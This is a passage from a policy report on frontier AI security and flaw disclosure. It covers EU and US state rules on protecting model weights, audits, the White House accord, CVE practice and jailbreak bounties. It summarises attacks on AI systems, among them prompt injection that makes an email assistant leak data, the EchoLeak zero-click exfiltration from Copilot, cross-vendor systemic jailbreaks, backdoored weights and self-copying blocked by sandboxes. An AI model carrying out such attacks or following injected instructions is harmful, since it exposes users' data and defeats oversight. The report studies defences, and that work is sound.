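- background checks on staff who could read or change the weights
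- sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering
- intrusion detection on all networks and devices, and a team that responds to alerts

Some measures, including reviews by outside security experts, apply only "as appropriate". A signatory can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. Before putting a model on the market, the signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains its security goal, its measures, any substitutions, and how far the measures follow recognised guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance. The AI Office can therefore learn much more about a developer's security than an integrator can.

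The Code's security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense if the purpose is to prevent the misuse of stolen weights, since a thief could download a better model for free. But integrators often choose older or smaller models because they cost less, so thousands of products could depend on an exempt model. A break-in at its developer would harm their users just as much as if the model were not exempt. Article 55 has no such exemption, so a developer would still have to adequately protect any model in the systemic-risk category.

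### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish an account of how they protect their model weights. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, with definitions and thresholds that closely match those of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

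Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Much of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers need not publish a "frontier AI framework" until 1 January 2028. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by outsiders or by its own staff.

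The Act sets no minimum level of security. Each developer decides what to promise in its framework and must then keep those promises, so a developer that promises little has little to comply with. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

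The Act does not define "unreleased", so it is also not entirely clear which weights the duty covers. The word naturally means any weights that the developer has not published for download, which would include those of a model that customers rent. A narrower reading would cover only models that the developer has not launched yet, but this would make little sense as a protection against theft, since a thief could misuse a launched model too.

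Integrators may not learn much from the published framework, because the developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a full description of the defences would help an attacker. But an integrator comparing two suppliers may find only general statements about encryption and access control.

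Integrators also cannot enforce these laws, because only the attorney general can do so in all three states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For any company large enough to have the framework duty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum penalty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

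### What the protection of weights leaves out

Suppose a criminal steals the password of an engineer at a developer and uses it to change the software that passes prompts to the model, so that every prompt from a certain e-mail assistant also goes to an outside server. The criminal can now read the mail of everyone who uses the assistant, without having stolen or altered the model's weights.

This attack falls outside the scope of RAND's levels. It does not affect the weights, so the Illinois provision on weights does not cover it either. The framework as a whole deals with "catastrophic risk", which Illinois defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The EU's Code requires security measures that keep "systemic" risks acceptable, and the theft of one company's invoices is unlikely to qualify. Article 55 might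 cover more, since it requires protection for the model without mentioning weights, and the recitals list servers and data sets among the things to secure. But it applies only to models with systemic risk and does not specifically address customers' prompts.

Many of the measures would still make the break-in harder. Multifactor login might stop the criminal at the start, and intrusion detection might reveal the altered software. Measures at the lower levels mostly improve the security of the whole company. Measures specific to weights, such as the register of copies or limits on who can read the weights, would not help the assistant's users.

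Updates are another gap. The state laws and the Code both cover some forms of tampering, and an attacker who secretly retrained a model to write insecure code would have to modify its weights. But much of what an integrator experiences as "the model" is outside the weights. Anthropic's routing error in 2025 and its changes to Claude Code in April 2026 were both outside the weights, and neither involved an attacker. A standard designed to prevent theft doesn't require a developer to test such changes before customers receive them, or to be able to undo them quickly.

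At the highest security levels, protecting the weights can conflict with keeping the service running. Under SL5, a developer must put security well ahead of availability. For example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent production problem. The experts whom RAND interviewed also disagreed about limiting how fast a system can send out data. Some thought this would hinder thieves with little effect on customers, while others thought it would not work and would seriously harm legitimate use. This disagreement matters to integrators whose products need long answers quickly.

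Other rules and arrangements partly address integrators' security concerns. Privacy law protects personal data in prompts, and the EU's NIS 2 Directive covers the security of many online services. Integrators also rely on contracts and on general audit reports such as SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls. A SOC 2 report always covers security and can also cover availability and confidentiality, which concern integrators more directly than the theft of model weights does. These reports are customary, but the frontier AI laws do not require them.

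### How outsiders check compliance

#### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act's framework section, which includes following its own framework. A company that later becomes a large developer has 90 days before the duty applies.

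The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted framework, but the developer may require it to read documents on site and restrict note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but could make the audit slower and less thorough.

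The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State authorities can ask for access to the report, but the Illinois Act lets the developer redact their copy too, so the auditor may be the only outsider who has seen the unredacted report.

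The audit does not have to establish whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promises to protect its weights against criminals, and does so, can pass even if a foreign intelligence service could easily steal them. The auditor may recommend improvements to how the developer ensures compliance, but the section does not require it to say that the developer is defending against the wrong attacker.

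#### The Commission's information requests

The Commission made its first regulatory move under the AI Act in August 2026, when it sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

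The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. An integrator could not have concluded anything about its supplier from whether the supplier received a request, because the Commission might have left out a supplier that had already answered the same questions informally.

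Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers. It can also obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce a risk. These powers are stronger than an Illinois auditor's, but the Commission decides when to use them, while the Illinois audit happens every year whether or not anybody suspects a problem.

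The Commission's staff is small for this work. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, though ENISA also provides support. That is little more than one safety employee for each of the 30 companies that received a request. A team that size could read the companies' written answers but could not test their defences.

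#### The White House accord

The American federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

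An external auditor under the accord might check much the same things as an auditor in Illinois, and might start sooner. But a signatory that dismissed its auditor would break no law. If the signatory had told customers it was following the accord, the FTC might be able to act under the general ban on deceptive practices. Amazon and Microsoft, which host other companies' models, were not among the six signatories, so the accord does not directly cover many of the places where copies of the weights are stored.

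Illinois can let a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the state's own. The federal rule must have incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois Act. It can be a guidance document as well as a law or regulation, but a voluntary accord seems unlikely to meet these conditions.

### Four ways to run a compliance system

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) asked how the United States could get developers to adopt better security. They studied seven existing systems in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts, and described four possible models. The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried the first three models on frontier developers.

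| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards | High | High | High |
| Government authorises developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry body certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves and cooperate with government | Low | Low | Low |

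Under the first model, Congress would pass a law and an institute in the Department of Commerce would enforce it. The amount of computing used in training would determine how strict the rules are. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against attacks by states, and government hackers would test their defenses. Developers of models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations would only have to register their models, meet basic standards and certify their own compliance. The baseline measures would roughly correspond to RAND's security level 3 (SL3), and the higher requirements to SL3 and SL4.

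The proposed penalties start at $100,000 for problems such as missing documents and $10 million for systemic failures. A developer with systemic failures might also pay perhaps another $5 million for each day until it fixes them, up to a cap of around 2% of annual revenue. The institute could also suspend the training or release of a model. The researchers found that existing regulators rarely use such powers and normally give companies a chance to correct the problem first. Because this approach would cover every high-risk developer, the researchers expect it to produce the best security and cost the industry the most.

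The second approach would use the government's position as a customer. A developer that wanted federal agencies to use its models would need an authorisation, which would depend on an audit by an accredited assessor and on continued monitoring. The requirements would be stricter for models that handle more sensitive data. Developers could avoid the requirements by not selling to the government, so requirements that were too demanding would drive companies away.

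Of the four, this plan comes closest to what integrators need. A federal agency that uses a model through a cloud host is in much the same position as an integrator and has the same reason to worry about tampering that makes the model's answers wrong. Mitch and colleagues note that developers can already reach agencies through government-approved cloud services without applying the full set of security controls to their own development environments. So a certificate for the host's platform does not show that the model was safe from tampering before it got there. However, the plan relied partly on extending a White House policy on secure software development, which the budget office withdrew in January 2026.

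In the third model, developers would found a body that writes standards, arranges audits and publishes a list of certified companies. The companies know their own systems best and might take rules more seriously if they helped to write them. But they might also write weak rules so that everybody can join. The researchers cite PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, as one example, but argue that even industry-run systems of this kind have depended on powers granted by government, which the AI industry's bodies do not have. Without them, a body would have to rely on publicly naming members that fail, which could discourage companies from joining.

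The fourth model has no common standard. Government and industry would share intelligence about attackers, and developers could get help with testing their defences and vetting their staff. This would impose no requirements on companies, but security would remain uneven. The White House accord similarly relies on the companies' own commitment, though it adds an auditor. The EU is closer to the first model because it has a law and large fines, but its detailed standard is voluntary and companies choose their own security goal. Illinois combines mandatory audits with promises that each developer writes for itself.

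Mitch and colleagues think the choice of regulatory approach should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier models are and whether the market gives developers enough reason to protect them. If theft could lead to a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people who are not the developer's customers, which makes government enforcement easier to justify. This argument is weaker for integrators, because they pay the developer and could in principle demand better security or switch to a competitor. In practice, a small integrator has little bargaining power, and it cannot reward a developer for better security if it cannot tell which developer has it.

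### Whether anyone can audit a frontier developer

One objection to mandatory audits is that the profession they require does not yet exist. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but there is no agreed method for auditing a frontier developer. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues described AI security standards as underdeveloped, and the American standards agency NIST and the international body ISO were reportedly still preparing technical standards. If every auditor uses its own method, customers cannot compare the results, and a developer could choose the auditor with the easiest method. The ban on paying for a good result would not entirely prevent this, because an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

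The audit duty starts about a year and a half after the Illinois legislature passed the law, which MultiState notes gives specialists a chance to build the necessary expertise. There are also only a few frontier developers, so a small number of competent teams might be enough. The law allows audit firms to contract outside experts, so an established firm could combine its auditing experience with the knowledge of AI researchers. These points help with the shortage of people more than with the lack of a common method.

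Supporters of audits can also point out that much of the security work is not new. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes an American standard for protecting sensitive government information, and SL4 includes the strictest of the government's three standard levels for cloud services. Assessors already check companies against both. Some developers already pay outsiders to try to break into their systems. Auditors can use existing methods to check whether a register of weight copies is complete or whether former employees can still log in.

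This reply is convincing for ordinary security controls, but less so for whether a developer could keep out a hostile state. The experts RAND consulted could not agree on which measures would achieve that, so an auditor cannot settle the question with a checklist. If a test team fails to steal the weights, that shows only that this team could not do it in the time it had. The Illinois audit must also cover how a developer assesses catastrophic risks, where auditors have even less established practice to draw on.

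The lack of a common method is less of an obstacle in Illinois than it would be under a law that required a particular level of security, because the auditor checks whether the developer kept its own written promises. That is feasible by 2028 if the promises are specific. An auditor can test almost nothing in the promise "we restrict access to weights", but can check a promise such as "no more than 50 people can read the weights, and we review the list every six months". Developers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, since they could fail an audit against the specific one.

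## Finding, reporting and fixing flaws in a model

No developer can promise to have found every flaw in its model before release. Customers, academics and paid bug hunters find many of them afterwards. Their reports lead to repairs only if someone at the right company acts on them and someone knows how to repair the model.

### Coordinated disclosure for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a backup program lets strangers read stored files. She first tells the vendor in private. The vendor's security team triages the report by trying to reproduce the problem, working out which versions have it and judging how serious it is. Engineers then write a fix. The vendor or another authorised organisation gives the vulnerability a CVE number. Once the fix is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions, and customers install the patch. The researcher gets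 public credit and sometimes a payment, called a bug bounty.

If a vendor ignores a researcher's report, or if several vendors' products have the same flaw, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, has done this work since 1988. It contacts the affected vendors, arranges an embargo on public disclosure, and publishes an advisory afterwards. No single vendor can suppress a finding forever under this system, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

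OpenAI follows much the same steps for the software around its models. Under its CVE policy (OpenAI, 2025), it aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, keeps the details confidential while it works on a fix, and asks the researcher to do the same. But the policy excludes "jailbreaks" (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules), hallucinations and other problems with the model's behaviour. OpenAI directs reports of those to separate channels.

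### What changes when the flaw is in a model

| Step | Installed program | Rented model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Goes to the program's vendor | Could belong with the integrator, the host or the developer | Could belong with the developer or whoever runs the copy |
| Triage | The same input usually gives the same result | The same input may fail only sometimes | As for a rented model, and the operator may have altered the weights |
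| Fix | Engineers correct the faulty code | Developer adds filters or retrains, often with partial success | Operator adds filters or installs new weights |
| CVE | Customary | Rare | Rare |
| Patch | Each customer installs it | Developer changes the service for everyone | Each operator decides, and old copies remain |

#### Reaching the right company

A person who gets an e-mail assistant to leak invoices sees only the integrator's brand, but the cause could be the integrator's standing instructions, the permissions it gave the assistant, or the model itself. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They recommend that companies that build on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the developer, or name the models they use and direct researchers to the developer's policy.

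Writing to the developer does not always help. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated response. When he and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools, they found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. Neither had a place to describe a jailbreak method rather than a particular answer.

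#### Reproducing the flaw

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a flaw may appear in only some attempts. Suppose an assistant follows a hidden instruction in one in 50 attempts. An engineer who tries the reported message ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and might close the report. If attackers sent a million such messages, the assistant would follow the instruction about 20,000 times. A useful report therefore has to include the number of attempts and how many of them showed the flaw.

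Piao and colleagues found that five vendors excluded reports of certain AI flaws because this variation kept researchers from reproducing them reliably. That is sensible for a strange answer that never recurs, but it would also exclude reports about the assistant in the example, which fails rarely but predictably.

Apparent evidence of a leak can also be something the model made up. In 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, received a report that seemed to show its model revealing internal settings. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made up the settings and nothing had leaked, though it accepted that the reporter had got past its safety rules. If an ordinary program prints out a password file, the file is almost certainly real, but a developer has to check a model's output against internal records to find out whether it is. Outside researchers cannot do this because they don't have those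 records.

Participants at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July described a sharp rise in security teams' workload as people used AI tools to search for vulnerabilities. Many of the resulting reports were duplicates or false alarms, and some described problems that the tools had hallucinated. A developer that opens a reporting channel to everyone should expect the same and will need staff to sort the reports.

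#### Repairing a hosted model

A programmer can often correct a software vulnerability by changing a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and usually nobody can identify which ones cause a flaw. The developer can put a filter in front of the model, change its instructions or train it further. Filters are quick to add, but an attacker may be able to reword the input until it passes. Further training can make the flawed behaviour less likely without eliminating it.

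Testing cannot prove that the flaw is gone. If a retrained model resists all 1,000 attempts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that future attempts resemble the tested ones, but attackers change their wording until something works, so their success rate may be higher.

Retraining can also change the format of answers for customers who never had the problem. Versions that customers fine-tuned from the old model keep the flaw until somebody retrains them too.

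A hosted model is in one respect much easier to fix than software that contained Log4j. The developer can change its own service once, and every integrator using that service gets the change without installing anything. If the developer also sells the model through cloud hosts, it has to get the new version to them too.

#### Copies that nobody can recall

Releasing a corrected version of an open-weight model does not fix the copies people have already downloaded or the variants trained from them. Filters that run separately from the weights do not solve this either, because whoever operates a copy can leave them out.

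How much a corrected release helps depends on who benefits from the flaw. If strangers can use hidden instructions to steal email through an integrator's assistant, the integrator wants to install the corrected weights, and a clear warning from the developer would help a lot. If the flaw is a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, the person running the copy of the model may be the attacker. An attacker has no reason to install the fix, so a later release cannot undo the harm.

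#### One flaw in several developers' models

Rival models can share a flaw even though their developers share no code. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on many services. It lists eight affected companies for the first and seven for the second, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The two researchers who found the jailbreaks did not have to negotiate with all of those companies themselves.

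CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17. CERT/CC reported that various vendors had changed their services, but its page carries a statement from only one of the seven companies it lists as notified, DeepSeek. DeepSeek's entry reads "not affected" for the first jailbreak, even though the same note lists its service among those affected. DeepSeek explained that it considered the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. An integrator could not tell from these entries whether its supplier had fixed anything.

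### What AI vendors accept

Two studies have measured how well reporting works in practice. Piao and colleagues looked for written policies on reporting flaws at 264 vendors, which they took from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and search engines. They found policies for 168 vendors and no reporting channel for the other 96, or 36%. Only 48 vendors explicitly mentioned AI flaws.

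They then sorted the vendors into three groups:

- 46 were "proactive", meaning that they explained how to report AI flaws
- 115 were "silent", with a way to report vulnerabilities but no mention of AI
- 103 were "restrictive", because they refused AI reports or had no channel

The label "restrictive" is too strong for most of the 103 in that group. Only seven explicitly refused AI reports, while the other 96 had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. The lack of a visible channel does not amount to refusing reports. Cursor, a code editor among the 96, had patched a flaw that let outsiders run code through hidden instructions to its assistant.

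Developers did better than other vendors. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel for reporting flaws, and 48% mentioned AI flaws, compared with 17% of other vendors. So an integrator may be harder to reach than the developer whose model it uses.

The policies also differed by type of flaw. The table shows how often vendors accepted or excluded some of the common types.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
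|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by extracting it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in the model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but it makes sense that vendors accept a flaw more readily when it breaks a familiar security rule, such as keeping one customer's data away from another. Google excluded jailbreaks from its rewards partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI kept model safety problems out of its bounty programme because it did not consider them separate bugs that it could fix directly. An integrator whose assistant invents refunds might therefore find that no vendor considers this a security matter.

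In the second study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and databases of AI failures. They recorded the questions on each form and what happens to a report after it is submitted. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine who worked for AI developers and 14 academics.

Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields (one of OpenAI's) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI). The experts disagreed about the right length. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while the staff who handle reports wanted enough detail to act on.

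The figure for coordination may make it look better than it is. Three of those eight systems belong to developers, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that the developers' reporting channels existed. The consultation mostly covered North America and Europe, so it provides little evidence about Chinese developers or the people who test their models.

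### Whether a model should get a CVE number

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe the programme as a voluntary, international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The programme authorises organisations, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to issue CVE numbers for vulnerabilities.

Few of these numbers concern attacks on AI. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries published since 2021. The system put 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, in AI-related categories. Most of those were ordinary bugs in the software used to build or run AI, and only 0.52% of all entries involved attacks on the AI itself. Because an AI system did the sorting, the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture.

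NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this state of affairs. It compares a model to a database that runs whatever query it receives. If a website passes a stranger's query to the database unchecked, the website is at fault. NVIDIA would give a model a CVE number only if the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee, and the number would help users fix that particular model. It thinks attacks on models almost never meet both conditions, because every model is open to the same general kinds of attack.

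The second condition is reasonable, but the first is too strict. NVIDIA argues that a model that follows a malicious prompt is only applying its training. But a program with a vulnerability is also only executing its code, and such vulnerabilities still receive CVE numbers. Some flaws are also specific to particular versions of a model. If version 3 follows a certain hidden instruction and version 4 does not, a CVE number would give integrators a definite reason to upgrade.

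NVIDIA makes one exception, for weights that an attacker has altered in training so that a secret trigger changes the model's behaviour. People can identify and replace such a file. The same reasoning might justify giving other serious flaws in downloadable weights their own numbers, since each operator has to act and needs to know which file is affected.

A vulnerability identifier may have no use for a hosted service once the vendor has repaired the only running copy. OpenAI generally issues identifiers only for software it distributes, not for flaws on its own servers. This spares customers alerts about flaws they cannot patch, but an integrator might never learn that its users' data had been at risk for several months.

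In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook from its AI working group on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers. The group thought most problems arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. An earlier proposal, *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024), would have set up a separate database with its own "AI-CVE" numbers. Each entry would record the model and version, the root cause, and the affected products. The list of products would be particularly useful to integrators, but somebody would have to know which products contain the model.

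Developers may soon have clearer duties for flaws they find in other companies' software than for flaws in their own models. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial for AI companies whose tools find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Participants must have a human check each finding, warn the supplier before making it public and propose a fix where feasible. The pilot does not cover reports about the participants' own models.

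#### EchoLeak

The best-known CVE for an AI assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security, who discovered and named the flaw in 2025, found that an outsider could get Copilot to disclose information from a user's connected services without the user clicking on anything.

The researchers devised the attack in January 2025 and Microsoft repaired its servers in May, according to a post on a Norton user forum, *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April and published the entry on 11 June (Lutra Security, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). The flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft reported that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability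 enabled data exfiltration*.

The entry sensibly names Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product, because a model on its own has no mailbox or files to leak. Copilot was vulnerable because it combined a model that follows instructions with text from strangers, access to private data and a way for information to get out. Microsoft designed that combination and could block the attack without waiting for a better model.

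Microsoft also chose to give a CVE number to a flaw in a service that customers cannot patch. GCVE's copy of the record, *CVE-2025-32711*, has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Microsoft did the same in 2026 for another information leak in the assistant, and stated again in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* that customers did not have to act. Under OpenAI's policy, a similar flaw on its own servers would generally not have received a number. Whether the public can look up a flaw in a hosted assistant therefore depends partly on which company runs it.

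Other integrators could learn from the entry only that outsiders could inject commands into Copilot to obtain information. That was enough to recognise the type of attack, but a company that had built its own e-mail assistant would not have had Copilot on its list of components, so an automatic search of that list would have found nothing. Somebody would have had to read the news, see the resemblance and check the company's own product. Even with ordinary software, inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it, as an engineer from Red Hat explained at the CVE Program's July forum.

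There is little evidence on whether other companies made that check. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025 after a report in June. Microsoft was therefore not the only company with this kind of problem, but it is unclear whether EchoLeak led anyone to find the flaw in ChatGPT.

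### Legal protection for researchers

To find a flaw, a researcher often has to break the developer's terms of use, for example by asking for dangerous information to see whether the model refuses. The developer could then close her account or sue her. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to do either to people who test in good faith and follow the stated rules.

Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that do not. The protection may not cover the most sensitive work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that a researcher who tests a jailbreak may fall outside a safe harbour if the vendor has excluded jailbreaks from its programme. A researcher who tests an integrator's e-mail assistant also sends prompts to the host and the developer, whose rights the integrator cannot waive.

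Some programmes offer researchers protection and money in exchange for silence. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and submit their work for grading against criteria they cannot see. Anthropic bars participants from disclosing flaws without its consent, even after it has fixed them. A researcher who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not know whether she is free to tell that competitor.

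Barton-Cooper and Gleave much prefer the cyber programme that Anthropic set up after the suspension of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other vendors and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company evidently considers such openness possible, although it has not extended it to weapons.

### Whether developers must run a programme

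The main laws on frontier AI do not appear to impose a general duty to accept reports of every kind of model flaw. The closest European rule, in the Cyber Resilience Act, requires a published disclosure policy from December 2027, but it probably does not apply to a model offered only through an API. Where it does apply, it covers vulnerabilities that affect a product's security, so a developer could still refuse reports of hallucinations.

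Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models but does not mention outside reports of flaws. Signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice also undertake not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and their disclosure procedures may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These commitments protect people who assess systemic risks, but they do not clearly help someone who finds, for example, that an e-mail assistant leaks invoices.

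US state laws on frontier AI would require a large developer to run a reporting programme only if it had promised one in its published framework.

Without a duty to acknowledge reports of flaws, a developer can have an incentive not to accept them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of known risks could later help somebody sue the developer for negligence. This is a poor reason for silence, because an ignored e-mail could also help such a lawsuit, but it may still influence a company's lawyers. A law that required developers to acknowledge reports would remove the option of staying silent.

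### Proposals for a better system

Longpre and other researchers called for better flaw reporting in 2025, and their later work kept the principle that all flaws should be reportable. Piao and colleagues summarise the wider calls for reform as standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. Legal protection can start with a change to one company's policy, while relaying reports requires several companies to cooperate.

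Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI after their study as an attempt to relay flaw reports to the organisations concerned. The reporter fills in one form with only six compulsory fields, and the tool produces a report that other organisations' software can read. If the report names a model, the tool suggests relevant developers, databases and coordinators. The reporter chooses who receives the report, or can download it without sending it to anyone. The tool keeps no central store of reports, so it holds no collection of unfixed flaws that an attacker could steal.

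Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws, and their comments led to changes such as clearer terms and an "unknown" option. Nobody has shown that the tool gets flaws fixed faster. Several organisations have agreed to receive its reports, but a developer that receives one can still ignore it. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that integrators inherit, which pass from one system to another through fine-tuning or an API.

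Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who is submitting, grade each jailbreak on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and relevant government body at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the researcher publish and would pay them a bounty from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish how long each developer takes to fix its models.

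Common grading would help because developers now judge reports about themselves, and a company that has boasted of its safeguards has a reason to play down a successful jailbreak. But a clearinghouse that depends on developers' money might face pressure too. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, and a clearinghouse would create more demand for that kind of expertise. The proposal focuses on developers and governments and does not cover how integrators would learn of a flaw in a model they use.

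Until such a body exists, the two authors want developers to accept reports all year round, publish their grading criteria and limit their NDAs. Under a limited NDA, researchers would keep the full prompts and the harmful answers secret, but could inform governments and other affected developers. They could also describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed.

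#### When there is no full fix

Embargoes on publishing a flaw work for ordinary software because they end with a patch. If a developer can only make a jailbreak less reliable, publishing it may teach attackers a method that still works some of the time. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences, given a few examples, can block a whole class of jailbreaks. Each side may be right about different jailbreaks, and blocking one class leaves the others working.

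A developer that cannot fully repair a flaw can still watch for its use, suspend accounts or restrict the affected feature, so Google's argument does not justify refusing private reports. Developers also cannot count on secrecy to keep attackers from discovering jailbreaks themselves. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

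The case for secrecy is strongest when a prompt that exploits the flaw could help someone build a weapon and the model's weights are available for download. Copies already downloaded will never get a fix, so waiting 90 days before publishing the prompt would achieve little. Even then, a developer could announce that the flaw exists and how serious it is without releasing the prompt.

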